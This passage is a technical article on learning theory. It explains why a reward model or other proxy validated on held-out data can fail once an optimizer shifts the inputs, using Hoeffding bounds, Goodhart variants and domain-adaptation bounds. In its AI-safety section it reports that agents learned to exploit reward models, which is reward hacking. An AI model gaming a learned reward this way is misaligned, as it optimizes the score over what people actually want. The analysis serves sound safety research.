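# Why a Proxy Validated on Past Data Loses Its Warrant Under Covariate Shift

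## What does a test on past data certify about a proxy?

A proxy is a score used in place of a true objective that is harder or impossible to measure directly. An exam mark is a proxy for what a student knows, and a computer's estimate of how tightly a molecule binds is a proxy for the result of a laboratory assay. Before relying on a proxy, people usually test it on cases where they have both the score and the true value, measuring how often or by how much the two disagree. If the result is good, they give the proxy to an optimizer, which is any procedure that searches for inputs with high scores, such as a training algorithm or an admissions office working down a ranked list.

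The optimizer then finds inputs unlike those in the test. The proxy's warrant is the reason the test result gave people to trust it on untested inputs. Domain adaptation, the part of learning theory that deals with predictors fitted to one population and applied to another, addresses how far that warrant extends once the inputs change. Even on inputs like those in the test, the warrant is weaker than people often assume.

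### A reward model from training to use

People who build chatbots want answers that users find good. They cannot ask a person about every answer that a model writes during training, so they train a second network, a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe. Labellers read a prompt and two completions (candidate answers) and choose the better one. The developers copy the language model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and fit the copy to the labellers' choices. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Under it, people prefer completion y₁ to completion y₂ with probability

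exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt and r is the score. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means that about 88% of choices go to the higher-scoring completion. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, draws the consequence that one can add the same constant to the score of every completion of a prompt without changing a single prediction. The scores rank the answers to a prompt, and their zero point is arbitrary.

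Here the reward model is the proxy, and the true objective is how good people would find the answer. To test the proxy, developers hold some comparisons back from training. The reward model gets a comparison right if it gives the higher score to the answer the labellers chose, so guessing gets half of them right. Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 comparisons covering ordinary chat, chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning, and tested more than 80 models on them. The top-ranked model got 97% of the reasoning comparisons right and 77% of those with trick questions.

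Accuracy on older test sets, which consist of comparisons left over from earlier projects, has a ceiling somewhere between 60 and 70% because the labellers disagree with one another. The test measures agreement with recorded choices, so if those choices are poor evidence of what people want, collecting more of them in the same way will not help. The mathematics below assumes that the labels are good evidence of what people want.

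The optimizer, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, but the training is meant to cause some drift. Zhao describes the result as "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". The labels came from one distribution of responses, and the optimized model produces another, which may contain many styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that the labellers rarely saw.

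### Past distribution and new distribution

Let P be the past distribution of inputs, from which the training and test data came, and Q the new distribution, on which someone now uses the proxy. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) uses the field's common names, "source" for P and "target" for Q. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. The density ratio q(x)/p(x) is how many times as likely the input x is under Q as under P. Suppose answers of more than 1,000 words make up 1% of the past data and 30% of what the optimized model writes. The density ratio on such answers then averages 30. If the optimized model writes in a format that P never produces, Q extends outside the support of P, and the ratio there is infinite.

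Covariate shift is a change in how often inputs (covariates) occur, while the relation between an input and its true value stays fixed. The term goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which covers situations such as sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed cases follow a different distribution from the whole population. Shimodaira proposed weighting the observations when fitting a model. In large samples, the best weight is the density ratio (an input's density in the population divided by its density in the observed cases) if the model's form is wrong, and no weighting is best if the form is right. This fits the intuition that such a shift does harm through errors the model already has, since a proxy that equalled the true value everywhere would stay right for any mix of inputs.

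Kouw and Loog illustrate covariate shift with a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer on the main square mostly meets people who live in the crowded centre and say "yes". People on the outskirts would say "no" wherever the interviewer stood, but the sample includes too few of them. In concept shift, the correct labels themselves change. If a clinic changes what it counts as a "complication", for example, the correct label changes for some of the same patients, so their old labels are now wrong as well as unrepresentative.

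The RewardBench results are detailed enough to calculate the effect of a covariate shift by hand. One reward model, built on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, ordered 97.8% of the ordinary chat comparisons correctly but only 50.7% of the tricky ones, which is no better than random guessing. If past data contained 95 ordinary comparisons for every 5 tricky ones, a test on that data would show an accuracy of about 95%. If the two kinds were equally common in use, accuracy would be about 74%, even though neither the model nor anyone's preferences had changed.

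### The held-out guarantee

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls splitting data into a training part and a test part the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. It works under three conditions. The developers must have fixed the proxy before they use the test cases, the test cases must be independent draws from P, and the error on each case must lie between 0 and 1. Comparisons meet the last condition if the right order counts as 0 and the wrong one as 1.

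Let ê be the average error on n test cases and e_P the average error under P, which nobody can observe. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, then gives for any margin τ

Pr( |ê − e_P| ≥ τ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²n).

To get a margin for a chosen confidence level 1 − δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve:

τ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 3,000 cases and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69, and the margin is √(3.69/6,000), or about 0.025. So if a reward model gets 10% of 3,000 held-out comparisons wrong, its developers can be 95% confident that its error rate on comparisons from P is between 7.5% and 12.5%. The 95% means that, of all the test sets of 3,000 cases they might have drawn, at most one in twenty would give a measured error more than 0.025 away from the true one.

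This result is strong given how little it assumes. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the network, the training method, or the complexity of the inputs. The developer must be able to sample from P but doesn't need to know what it looks like. Halving the margin, however, takes four times as many cases, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400.

A random tenth of the developers' own preference data more or less meets the requirement of independent draws from P by construction. RewardBench is about the right size for the calculation above, but it gathers its comparisons from eight different sources and includes many of them because they are hard, so they are not a random sample of any population that a chatbot developer cares about. A score on RewardBench can expose weaknesses that a random sample would miss, but Hoeffding's inequality does not let us infer an error rate on anyone's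 past data from that score.

Hoeffding's inequality also has to cover the least favourable case, an error rate near one half, so its bound is looser than necessary when failures are rare. Suppose a tester looks for one kind of failure, such as a reward model scoring a dangerous answer above a refusal, and finds none in 3,000 independent cases. If the true share of failures under P is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 5% at p = 0.001. The rule of three generalises this result. If a test finds no failures in n independent cases, the failure share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 cases that limit is 1 in 1,000, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives only 1 in 40.

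A test with no failures in 3,000 cases is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot that writes a million answers a day would produce about a thousand failures daily.

### What the average leaves open

The guarantee applies to e_P, which is an average over P, and not to any single input. A proxy with a 2% error rate may still be certain to fail on a particular input. The 2% is the probability of failure on an input drawn at random from P, so it doesn't apply to an input selected another way, such as by searching for high scores.

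The test also doesn't certify the proxy in regions that are rare under P. If a region has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a test set of 3,000 cases will contain nothing from it about three times in four. The proxy can be wrong on every input there and its average error will rise by at most 0.0001, far too little for the test to detect. Testing the proxy in that region requires cases from it, and the sample size in Hoeffding's formula is then the number of those cases. For example, one subset of RewardBench has 37 comparisons between chat answers of similar quality. Even if they were a random sample of such comparisons, the margin would be 0.22, so a measured accuracy of 70% would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 48% to 92%.

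Once an optimizer is at work, the gap between P and Q matters most. Kouw and Loog point out that Hoeffding's inequality describes how the measured error deviates from the true error only for the distribution that supplied the cases, so the standard guarantee does not hold across domains. A proxy that fails on 1 input in 1,000 under P will fail on half of the inputs under Q if all of its failures lie where inputs are 500 times as likely under Q as under P.

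Even three million test cases from P, enough to estimate e_P to within 0.001, would not reduce the uncertainty about the error under Q. Bounding that error requires some knowledge of how Q relates to P, which the test does not supply. Bounds that use such knowledge exist, but they hold only if it is correct.

### Using the same test set again

All this assumed the developers fixed the proxy before the test. In practice, they train several reward models, test them all and keep the best, or they change the training recipe after a disappointing result and retest on the same cases.

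Testing many proxies does little harm if the list is fixed in advance. A correction for simultaneous tests replaces ln(2/δ) in the formula with ln(2k/δ) for k proxies. For 80 reward models and 3,000 cases, the margin grows from 0.025 to 0.037 and then holds for all 80 at once, including the one that scores best. The margin grows slowly because k is inside a logarithm, so even a million proxies would raise it only to 0.054.

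Adaptive reuse is worse because each result influences what the developers try next, so the proxies come to depend on the cases used to test them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the resulting error can be. It describes a simulation with 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise and a label also chosen at random, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time. The cases were split evenly into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a small threshold, took the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training set, and let these vote on the label. The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set.

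For 10,000 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 0.014, but the measurement was off by more than nine times that. The inequality is sound, but it requires a classifier fixed before the test, and the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the attributes. The example is uncomfortable because a careful person might also check patterns against held-out data and keep the ones that persist.

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout that checks the analyst's results against the holdout set. If the training and holdout results agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added. This reveals so little about the holdout set that it remains usable for a very large number of questions, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout stopped the classifier from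 overfitting to the holdout set.

Outside simulations, the evidence on reuse is reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which participants repeatedly submit models against the same holdout set, and found little substantial overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives one reason, which is that models proposed for the same benchmark agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply, so testing a hundred of them is closer to testing a few.

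The competition results give no reassurance about optimizers, because they concern only the reuse of test data. Participants were trying to predict well on a fixed distribution, and nobody was searching for inputs on which the models' outputs were high. Reuse makes the measurement of e_P unreliable, which a fresh sample from P fully corrects. But when an optimizer moves the inputs from P to Q, a fresh sample from P only confirms the old number and doesn't measure the error on Q.

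### The same worry in AI safety

By 2018, AI safety researchers were already writing about loopholes in reward functions. Two papers that year examined the problem of unfamiliar inputs, one for metrics in general and the other for reward models.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands a December 2017 blog post by Garrabrant that separated four mechanisms behind the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. The mechanism that concerns changing inputs is extremal Goodhart, in which a relation between proxy and goal that held in ordinary situations may break down in unusual ones where the proxy is at its highest or lowest. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a form of this is called "out of sample prediction" in statistics and machine learning. In regressional Goodhart, by contrast,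 selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, which happens with any inexact proxy, even among ordinary inputs.

Extremal Goodhart comes in two forms. In "model insufficiency" the proxy is a simplification that is approximately right in the observed region. A low-degree polynomial can fit well there because the higher-order terms are small, but selecting for high scores favours inputs where those terms are large. Manheim and Garrabrant assume in this case that the true relationship is the same inside and outside the observed range, which is the covariate shift assumption. In a "change in regime" the proxy may be exactly right in the observed region and still fail beyond it. Their example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In their simplest model the goal equals the proxy plus a constant, which is x up to some threshold and y above it.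 Someone whose data all lie below the threshold can learn x to any precision but has no information about y.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

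Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the same difficulty in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan for training agents with learned rewards. Under the heading "feedback distribution", they observe that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on. But a reward model should also be accurate in states the agent has never visited, so that the agent explores the good ones and avoids the bad ones. They considered the shift more serious for the reward model than for the agent's policy, because further training can sometimes fix a policy as long as the reward model is intact.

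Leike and colleagues already had some evidence that the concern arose in practice, since agents in experiments had learned to exploit reward models that received no further feedback. They wrote that it was unclear what a principled solution would be. In the meantime, they suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a human, widening the training distribution until it includes all relevant cases, and collecting new feedback while the agent is still learning, so that the labels cover the states it visits.

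## How much can the error grow when the inputs change?

Under covariate shift, a proxy has the same expected error e(x) on an input x whether x came from P or from Q. Only the weight of each input in the average changes. The past error e_P and the new error e_Q are the averages of e(x) under P and Q, and an identity called the change of measure connects them:

e_Q = E_Q[e(x)] = E_P[w(x) e(x)], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

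E_P and E_Q are averages under the two distributions, and w(x) is the density ratio. The identity holds as long as P can produce every input that Q can. Knowing w(x) and e(x) at every input would be enough to calculate the new error exactly, but a test gives only the average of e(x), and people rarely know w(x). The bounds below instead use a single number for the distance between P and Q.

Suppose a single number x describes each input, such as the length of an answer on some scale, and past values of x follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An optimizer then moves the mean to 1, 2 or 3 and leaves the variance at 1. The proxy gets 2% of past inputs wrong, with an error counting as 1 and a correct output as 0. When the mean moves to 3, half of the new inputs exceed 3, compared with only about 1 in 740 past inputs.

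### Total variation

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. If the error on each input lies between 0 and 1, then

e_Q ≤ e_P + TV(P, Q).

The bound holds because e_Q − e_P is the sum over all inputs of (q(x) − p(x)) e(x). This sum is largest when the proxy is always wrong where q exceeds p and always right elsewhere, and it then equals the total variation distance. Feng and Tian (2024) derive the bound this way in *Lecture 2*, a set of slides on the theory of transfer learning. If errors are measured on a scale wider than 0 to 1, the bound is the distance times the width of the scale. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses that version to limit how far a model's average reward can change when its prompts are transformed differently in testing than in training.

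In the example, Q is denser than P everywhere above the midpoint between the two means. The distance is 0.38 for a shift of 1, 0.68 for 2 and 0.87 for 3, so the new error is at most 40%, 70% and 89%. Greater accuracy on past data would barely lower these bounds, since even a proxy with no past errors would have a bound of 87% at a shift of 3. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) sorts bounds by whether the distance is added to the past error or multiplies it. An additive bound like this one can't be smaller than the distance, however low the past error is.

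### The largest density ratio

If w(x) never exceeds some number W, the change of measure gives a multiplicative bound at once:

e_Q ≤ W × e_P.

The chatbot's answers of more than 1,000 words went from 1% of the past data to 30% of its output. If the density ratio is 30 on every long answer, a reward model with a past error of 0.1% has a new error of at most 3% by the density ratio bound, while the total variation bound is 29%. If the past error is 2%, the total variation bound is tighter, at 31% compared with 60% from the density ratio.

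The normal distributions have no W, because with a shift of s the ratio is exp(sx − s²/2), which grows without limit as x increases. The bound is therefore useless even for a tiny shift. A cutoff on x partly fixes this. At a shift of 1, the ratio stays below about 7 for every x up to 2.45, and 7% of new inputs lie beyond that point. If we count the proxy as wrong on all of those, the new error is at most 7 × 2% + 7%, or 21%. Finding W, or a good cutoff, requires knowing how the two distributions compare in their tails, where samples contain the fewest inputs.

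### The amplification factor

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that depends on the average density ratio instead of the largest. It limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

e_Q = E_P[w(x) e(x)] ≤ √E_P[w(x)²] × √E_P[e(x)²].

The last term is the past root-mean-square error. Under the other root, E_P[w²] equals E_Q[w], the average density ratio of the new inputs, because weighting by w turns an average under P into one under Q. It also equals 1 + χ²(Q‖P), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the variance of w under P. Hence

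new average error ≤ √(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) × past root-mean-square error.

The square root is the amplification factor. It is 1 when Q equals P and grows as new inputs concentrate where past inputs were rare.

*ProxPI* (Im, Lim and Lee, 2026), a paper on robot control, derives the chi-squared divergence between two normal distributions. When both variances are 1, the formula reduces to 1 + χ² = exp(s²), so the amplification factor, √(1 + χ²), is 1.65, 7.4 and 90 for shifts s of 1, 2 and 3. Squaring leaves errors of 0 and 1 unchanged, so the proxy's past root-mean-square error is √0.02, or 14%.

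| Shift | KL divergence (nats) | Amplification factor | Bound from total variation | Bound from amplification factor | Highest possible new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 40% | 23% | 15% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 70% | 104% | 48% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 89% | 1,273% | 83% |

The last column shows the error rate on new inputs if the proxy's errors lie in the worst possible place. The density ratio rises with x, so the worst proxy is wrong on the top 2% of past inputs, those above 2.05. At a shift of 3, 83% of new inputs are above 2.05, so a proxy with a 2% past error can be wrong on 83% of new inputs. The high bounds at that shift are therefore only partly due to loose mathematics.

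Greater accuracy on past data lowers this bound, but the past error allowed shrinks rapidly as the shift grows. To bring the bound down to 10%, the past error must be below 0.37% for a shift of 1, 0.018% for a shift of 2 and about 1 in 800,000 for a shift of 3. By the rule of three, a test that finds no failures would need about 820, 16,400 and 2.4 million cases respectively to establish these limits.

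Large shifts are also easier to produce than the example suggests. If 900 independent features of an input each move by 0.1 standard deviations, too little to notice in any one feature, the combined shift is √900 × 0.1 = 3 standard deviations, and the amplification factor is again 90.

Estimating the factor from samples is risky. At a shift of 3, the average density ratio under Q is about 8,100, and half of that average comes from inputs above 6, which Q produces about once in 740 draws. A sample of a few hundred new inputs will usually include none above 6, so the estimate will usually be far too low.

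### Why a small KL divergence can mislead

Developers of language models more often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log w(x) under Q, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for two normal distributions with equal variance, which is the squared shift divided by twice the variance. In the example, the KL divergences for shifts of 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0.5, 2 and 4.5 nats. Increasing the shift from 1 to 3 multiplies the KL divergence by 9 and the amplification factor by 55.

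In this example the amplification factor happens to equal e raised to the KL divergence. In general, the KL divergence gives only a lower limit on the factor, e raised to half the divergence, and no upper limit. If the mean stays at 0 and the variance doubles from 1 to 2, the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is infinite, by the formula in *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019). The KL divergence uses the logarithm of the density ratio, which shrinks the huge ratios in the tails that can magnify an error. A penalty that keeps the KL divergence small during training therefore does not by itself keep the amplification factor small.

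Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, connect these quantities. The Rényi divergence D_α has an adjustable order α. It is the KL divergence at α = 1, the logarithm of the average density ratio at α = 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. For errors between 0 and 1 and any α above 1, their result implies

e_Q ≤ (exp(D_α(Q‖P)) × e_P)^((α−1)/α).

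For normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by s, D_α is αs²/2, a special case of a formula in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018). At a shift of 1, the order α that gives the lowest bound is about 2.8, which reduces the bound from 23% to 20%. At a shift of 2, an order of 1.4 reduces it from above 100% to 73%, and at a shift of 3 no order brings it below 100%. As α approaches 1, the bound approaches 100% for any shift, so this method gives no guarantee from the KL divergence alone.

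### Estimating the shift from unlabelled inputs

The calculations so far have used the formulas for P and Q, which someone with only samples does not have. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that finite samples do not give an accurate estimate of total variation for arbitrary distributions. Total variation is also stricter than necessary, because it considers every set of inputs, including sets that no proxy of the kind in use could get wrong.

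Their alternative starts from a class H of classifiers, for example all the classifiers that one network architecture can represent. A reward model fits this description if its input is a prompt with two answers and its output is which answer is better. Any two classifiers h and h′ in the class disagree on some set of inputs, to which P and Q may give different probabilities. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in H:

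d(P, Q) = 2 max |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|.

The bound for a classifier h in the class is then

e_Q(h) ≤ e_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The term λ is the smallest sum of past and new error that any single classifier in H achieves, and h* is the classifier that achieves it. On a new input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, so e_Q(h) is at most e_Q(h*) plus the probability under Q that they disagree. Replacing Q by P changes that probability by at most half the divergence. Under P, the two can disagree only if one of them is wrong, which has a probability of at most e_P(h) + e_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound. The argument doesn't require covariate shift, since λ accounts for any change in the correct labels.

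The divergence depends only on where classifiers disagree with each other, so it can be estimated without knowing which ones are right. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by mixing past and new inputs and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimated divergence is 0. If it separates them perfectly, half the divergence is 1 and the bound excludes nothing. This can happen for harmless reasons. For example, an optimized chatbot might start every answer with a new stock phrase, which would make its answers easy to recognise even if the reward model scored them as accurately as before.

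Ben-David and colleagues tried the approximation on classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. They trained the classifiers on reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. The distances were still useful for ranking product types, since classifiers trained on more distant types made more errors on clothing.

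The method has two further weaknesses as a guarantee. A classifier trained in practice may miss some of the difference between the samples, so it gives a lower limit on the divergence, while the bound requires an upper one. The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, which grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. With 5,000 reviews from each side and the experiment's VC dimension of 1,601, that term alone is about 10, while the largest possible error is 1. The experimenters left it out and said they had too little data for the theorem to give meaningful numbers.

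### The term that needs new labels

More unlabelled data can improve the estimate of the divergence, but it gives no information about λ. In the normal example with a shift of 3, suppose H consists of classifiers that label inputs "good" above some threshold and "bad" below it, and the proxy uses a threshold of 0. In one possible world, every input above 0 is good. In another, inputs above 4 are bad, perhaps because answers that long are rambling. Within each world, the same rule applies to old and new inputs, so both worlds satisfy covariate shift.

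About nine in ten past tests with 3,000 cases would contain no input above 4, so the proxy would score perfectly on them in either world. Unlabelled samples from Q would also look the same in both. But λ is 0 in the first world and 0.16 in the second, where the proxy is wrong on 16% of new inputs. An evaluator would need labels for new inputs above 4 to distinguish the two worlds.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Someone with enough new labels to estimate λ accurately would not need the past data, and could measure a proxy's error on Q directly. For the product reviews, they treated λ as negligible because positive words stay positive, so a single classifier could probably work well for every product. The argument is plausible for reviews, but it rests on knowledge of language rather than the samples. For a reward model, the corresponding assumption is that some network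 of the same architecture would judge both the old and the optimized answers accurately.

Most published bounds have the same gap. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 of them. By their assessment, 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without labels from Q, even under covariate shift and when all new inputs lie inside the support of P. None of the 25 papers had computed the value of its whole bound.

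### Scores instead of classifications

Many proxies output a number, and the size of the error matters. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalised the HΔH-divergence to this case. Their discrepancy distance takes any two scoring functions in the class, measures the average loss between them under P and under Q, and finds the pair for which the two averages differ most:

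disc(P, Q) = max |E_P[L(h(x), h′(x))] − E_Q[L(h(x), h′(x))]|.

For instance, L can be the absolute difference between the scores. When L only records whether two classifications differ, the discrepancy equals half the HΔH-divergence. This divergence also doesn't involve true values, so one can estimate it from unlabelled samples as long as the class isn't too flexible.

Suppose every function in the class multiplies x by a slope, and the slopes differ by at most 0.2. With absolute differences as the loss, the discrepancy in the normal example is 0.07, 0.24 and 0.44 points for shifts of 1, 2 and 3. It grows roughly in proportion to the shift because two straight lines through the origin separate at a steady rate, whereas the amplification factor grows far faster. The discrepancy grows slowly because the class is narrow, so we can infer little from it about the proxy's true error if the true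 objective departs from a straight line.

The accompanying bound holds for losses that are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, as absolute differences do. It limits the new error of a proxy h to the sum of four terms:

- the new error of the function in the class that is best for Q
- the average loss, under P, between h and the function that is best for P
- the discrepancy
- the average loss, under P, between the two best functions

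If the same function is best for both distributions, the fourth term is zero. Mansour and colleagues show that their bound can then be considerably tighter than the one with λ, which in an extreme case includes the same error three times. Neither bound is always better, and theirs still requires new labels, since finding the best function for Q and its error requires true values from Q.

### A bound for reward models

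Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of a language model against a reward model. An input is now a prompt together with an answer. The past distribution combines the prompts that labellers saw with the answers of an earlier model or mixture of models, and the new one combines the prompts in use with the answers of the optimized model. The learned reward and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1. Their result is

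|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ amplification factor × past root-mean-square error,

where both averages are over the new distribution. If the past root-mean-square error is 0.05 and the amplification factor is 7.4, a chatbot with an average learned reward of 0.9 has an average true reward of at least 0.53. With a factor of 90 the true average could be anything from 0 to 1.

The first of Tang and colleagues' two assumptions is that the past distribution can produce every prompt and answer that the new one can, and that the chi-squared divergence between them is finite. Language models usually give every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so the past distribution often covers the new one even though the divergence is enormous. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. If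 an answer has 500 tokens and training makes each one 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times as likely.

Their second assumption, that the past mean-square error is bounded, holds automatically when both rewards lie between 0 and 1. But as Tang and colleagues note, the value of that error usually cannot be determined from preference comparisons. Since only the gaps between scores affect comparisons, a reward model could rank every pair of answers correctly and still score every answer to some prompts 0.3 too high. The accuracy that developers measure on held-out comparisons therefore does not give them the mean-square error used in the bound.

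The amplification factor is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor (a "policy" is the model being trained). The prompt factor measures how far the prompts in use differ from those that labellers saw. The policy factor measures how far the optimized model's answers differ from the earlier model's on the prompt where they differ most. If prompts shift by 1 standard deviation and answers by 2, as in the normal example, the factors are 1.65 and 7.4, so the amplification factor is at most about 12.

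This split helps with diagnosis. A chatbot's prompts may shift because new customers arrive, even without further training, while its answers shift because of the training. For a language model, the policy factor is also easier to study, because developers can compute the probability of any sampled answer under both the old and the new model, but they can't do this for the prompts people write. However, the policy factor is pessimistic because it takes the worst case, so one rare prompt on which the model has changed completely can make it huge.

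### Reading a bound that exceeds the scale

Breitholtz and Johansson also calculated such bounds for real neural networks. They built two tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with chest X-rays, in which the new images were at most about 11 times as likely under Q as under P. These conditions were favourable because covariate shift held and the density ratio was modest, both by construction. Even so, all four bounds they tested were above 1 at first, so a network that misclassified every new image would have satisfied them.

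Much of the excess came from terms for overfitting to the training data, which some of the bounds also multiply by the density ratio. The bounds became much tighter, and some fell below 1, when part of the training data was used to choose a reference network and the bounds depended on how far later training moved from it. A held-out test avoids those terms, but the shift still multiplies its margin of error. If a proxy gets 2% of 3,000 held-out cases wrong, its past error could be as high as 4.5% with Hoeffding's margin, and a largest density ratio of 11 raises that limit to 49%.

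A new-error bound of 49% guarantees only that the proxy will do about as well as a coin toss between two labels, and a bound above 100% guarantees nothing about the new inputs. These bounds are upper limits, not estimates of how often the proxy fails. A proxy whose 2% of errors are spread evenly over all values of x will be wrong on 2% of new inputs at any shift, even where the amplification bound is 1,273%. Another proxy, wrong only when x is above 2.05, will be wrong on 83% of new inputs at a shift of 3. Both have the same past error and the same bounds, so distinguishing them requires knowing where their errors lie.

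## When can past data give no guarantee at all?

Suppose developers have tested a reward model only on answers of up to 1,000 words, because the earlier chatbot never wrote longer ones. Imagine two worlds in which people have the same opinions of all those answers. In the first world, the reward model also predicts what people think of longer answers. In the second, it is wrong about all of them. Labellers would have made the same choices in both worlds, so a test on the past data would have given the same result, whatever its size.

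Any method that turns past data into a limit on the error must therefore give the same limit in both worlds. That limit has to hold in the second world, so it can't be below 100% for longer answers. If 30% of the optimized chatbot's answers have more than 1,000 words, no valid limit on its overall error is below 30%, even for a reward model that made no mistakes on the past data. Assuming covariate shift doesn't rule out either world, because in each one people judge a given answer the same way whenever it appears.

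The test doesn't change the relative odds of the two worlds, because both made the result equally likely. A developer may reasonably find the second world far-fetched, but if they thought the first was 99 times as likely before the test, the odds are still 99 to 1 afterwards. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) takes this approach, using a probability distribution over labelling rules. Past data can eliminate many rules, but they don't change the relative odds of two rules that agree on all past inputs.

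### Regions that past data rarely reach

A language model gives almost every answer at least a tiny probability, so few answers lie outside the support of P. But the argument also applies to regions that are rare under P. As in the earlier example, a test of 3,000 cases has about a 74% chance of missing a region with a probability of 1 in 10,000. When the test misses it, a flawless proxy gets the same result as one that is wrong throughout the region.

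Suppose the optimizer puts half its output in that region, so the flawed proxy has a new error of at least 50%. Suppose also that a method for computing error limits is right at least 95% of the time in either world. Then in the flawed world, at most 5% of tests can miss the region and still produce a limit below 50%. Tests that miss the region are equally likely in the flawless world and produce the same limits there. So in at least 69% of tests (the 74% that miss the region, minus 5%), the method must give the flawless proxy a limit of 50% or more.

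The density ratio bound gives a similar result. The region is 5,000 times as likely under Q as under P, and a test with no failures in 3,000 cases is consistent with a past error rate as high as 0.1%, so the bound on the error rate under Q is 500%. About 30,000 cases would reduce the chance of missing the region to 5%. For a region with a probability of 1 in a million, it would take 3 million.

### What unlabelled inputs can add

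Developers usually have plenty of unlabelled new inputs, which they might use to adapt the proxy. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves limits that apply to every method of doing so. In the paper, a learner receives a labelled sample from P and an unlabelled sample from Q, both arbitrarily large, and may output any classifier. The learner succeeds if its classifier's error on Q is close to that of the best classifier in a given class H.

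The 2009 bound in the previous section adds λ and half the HΔH-divergence to the past error, so a learner with a low past error does well on new data if both terms are small. Ben-David and colleagues found that assuming covariate shift could not replace either condition.

Their first theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough for a guarantee. In a numerical version of the construction, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and H consists of classifiers that label everything below some threshold "good" and the rest "bad". Past inputs are spread almost evenly over the whole range, and all are good except those between 0.97 and 0.99, which are bad. New inputs all lie above 0.99. Above 0.99, inputs fall only on the points of a fine grid, with past inputs on the odd-numbered points and new inputs on the even-numbered ones. The odd points are good. There are two possible worlds, one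 where the even points are all good and one where they are all bad.

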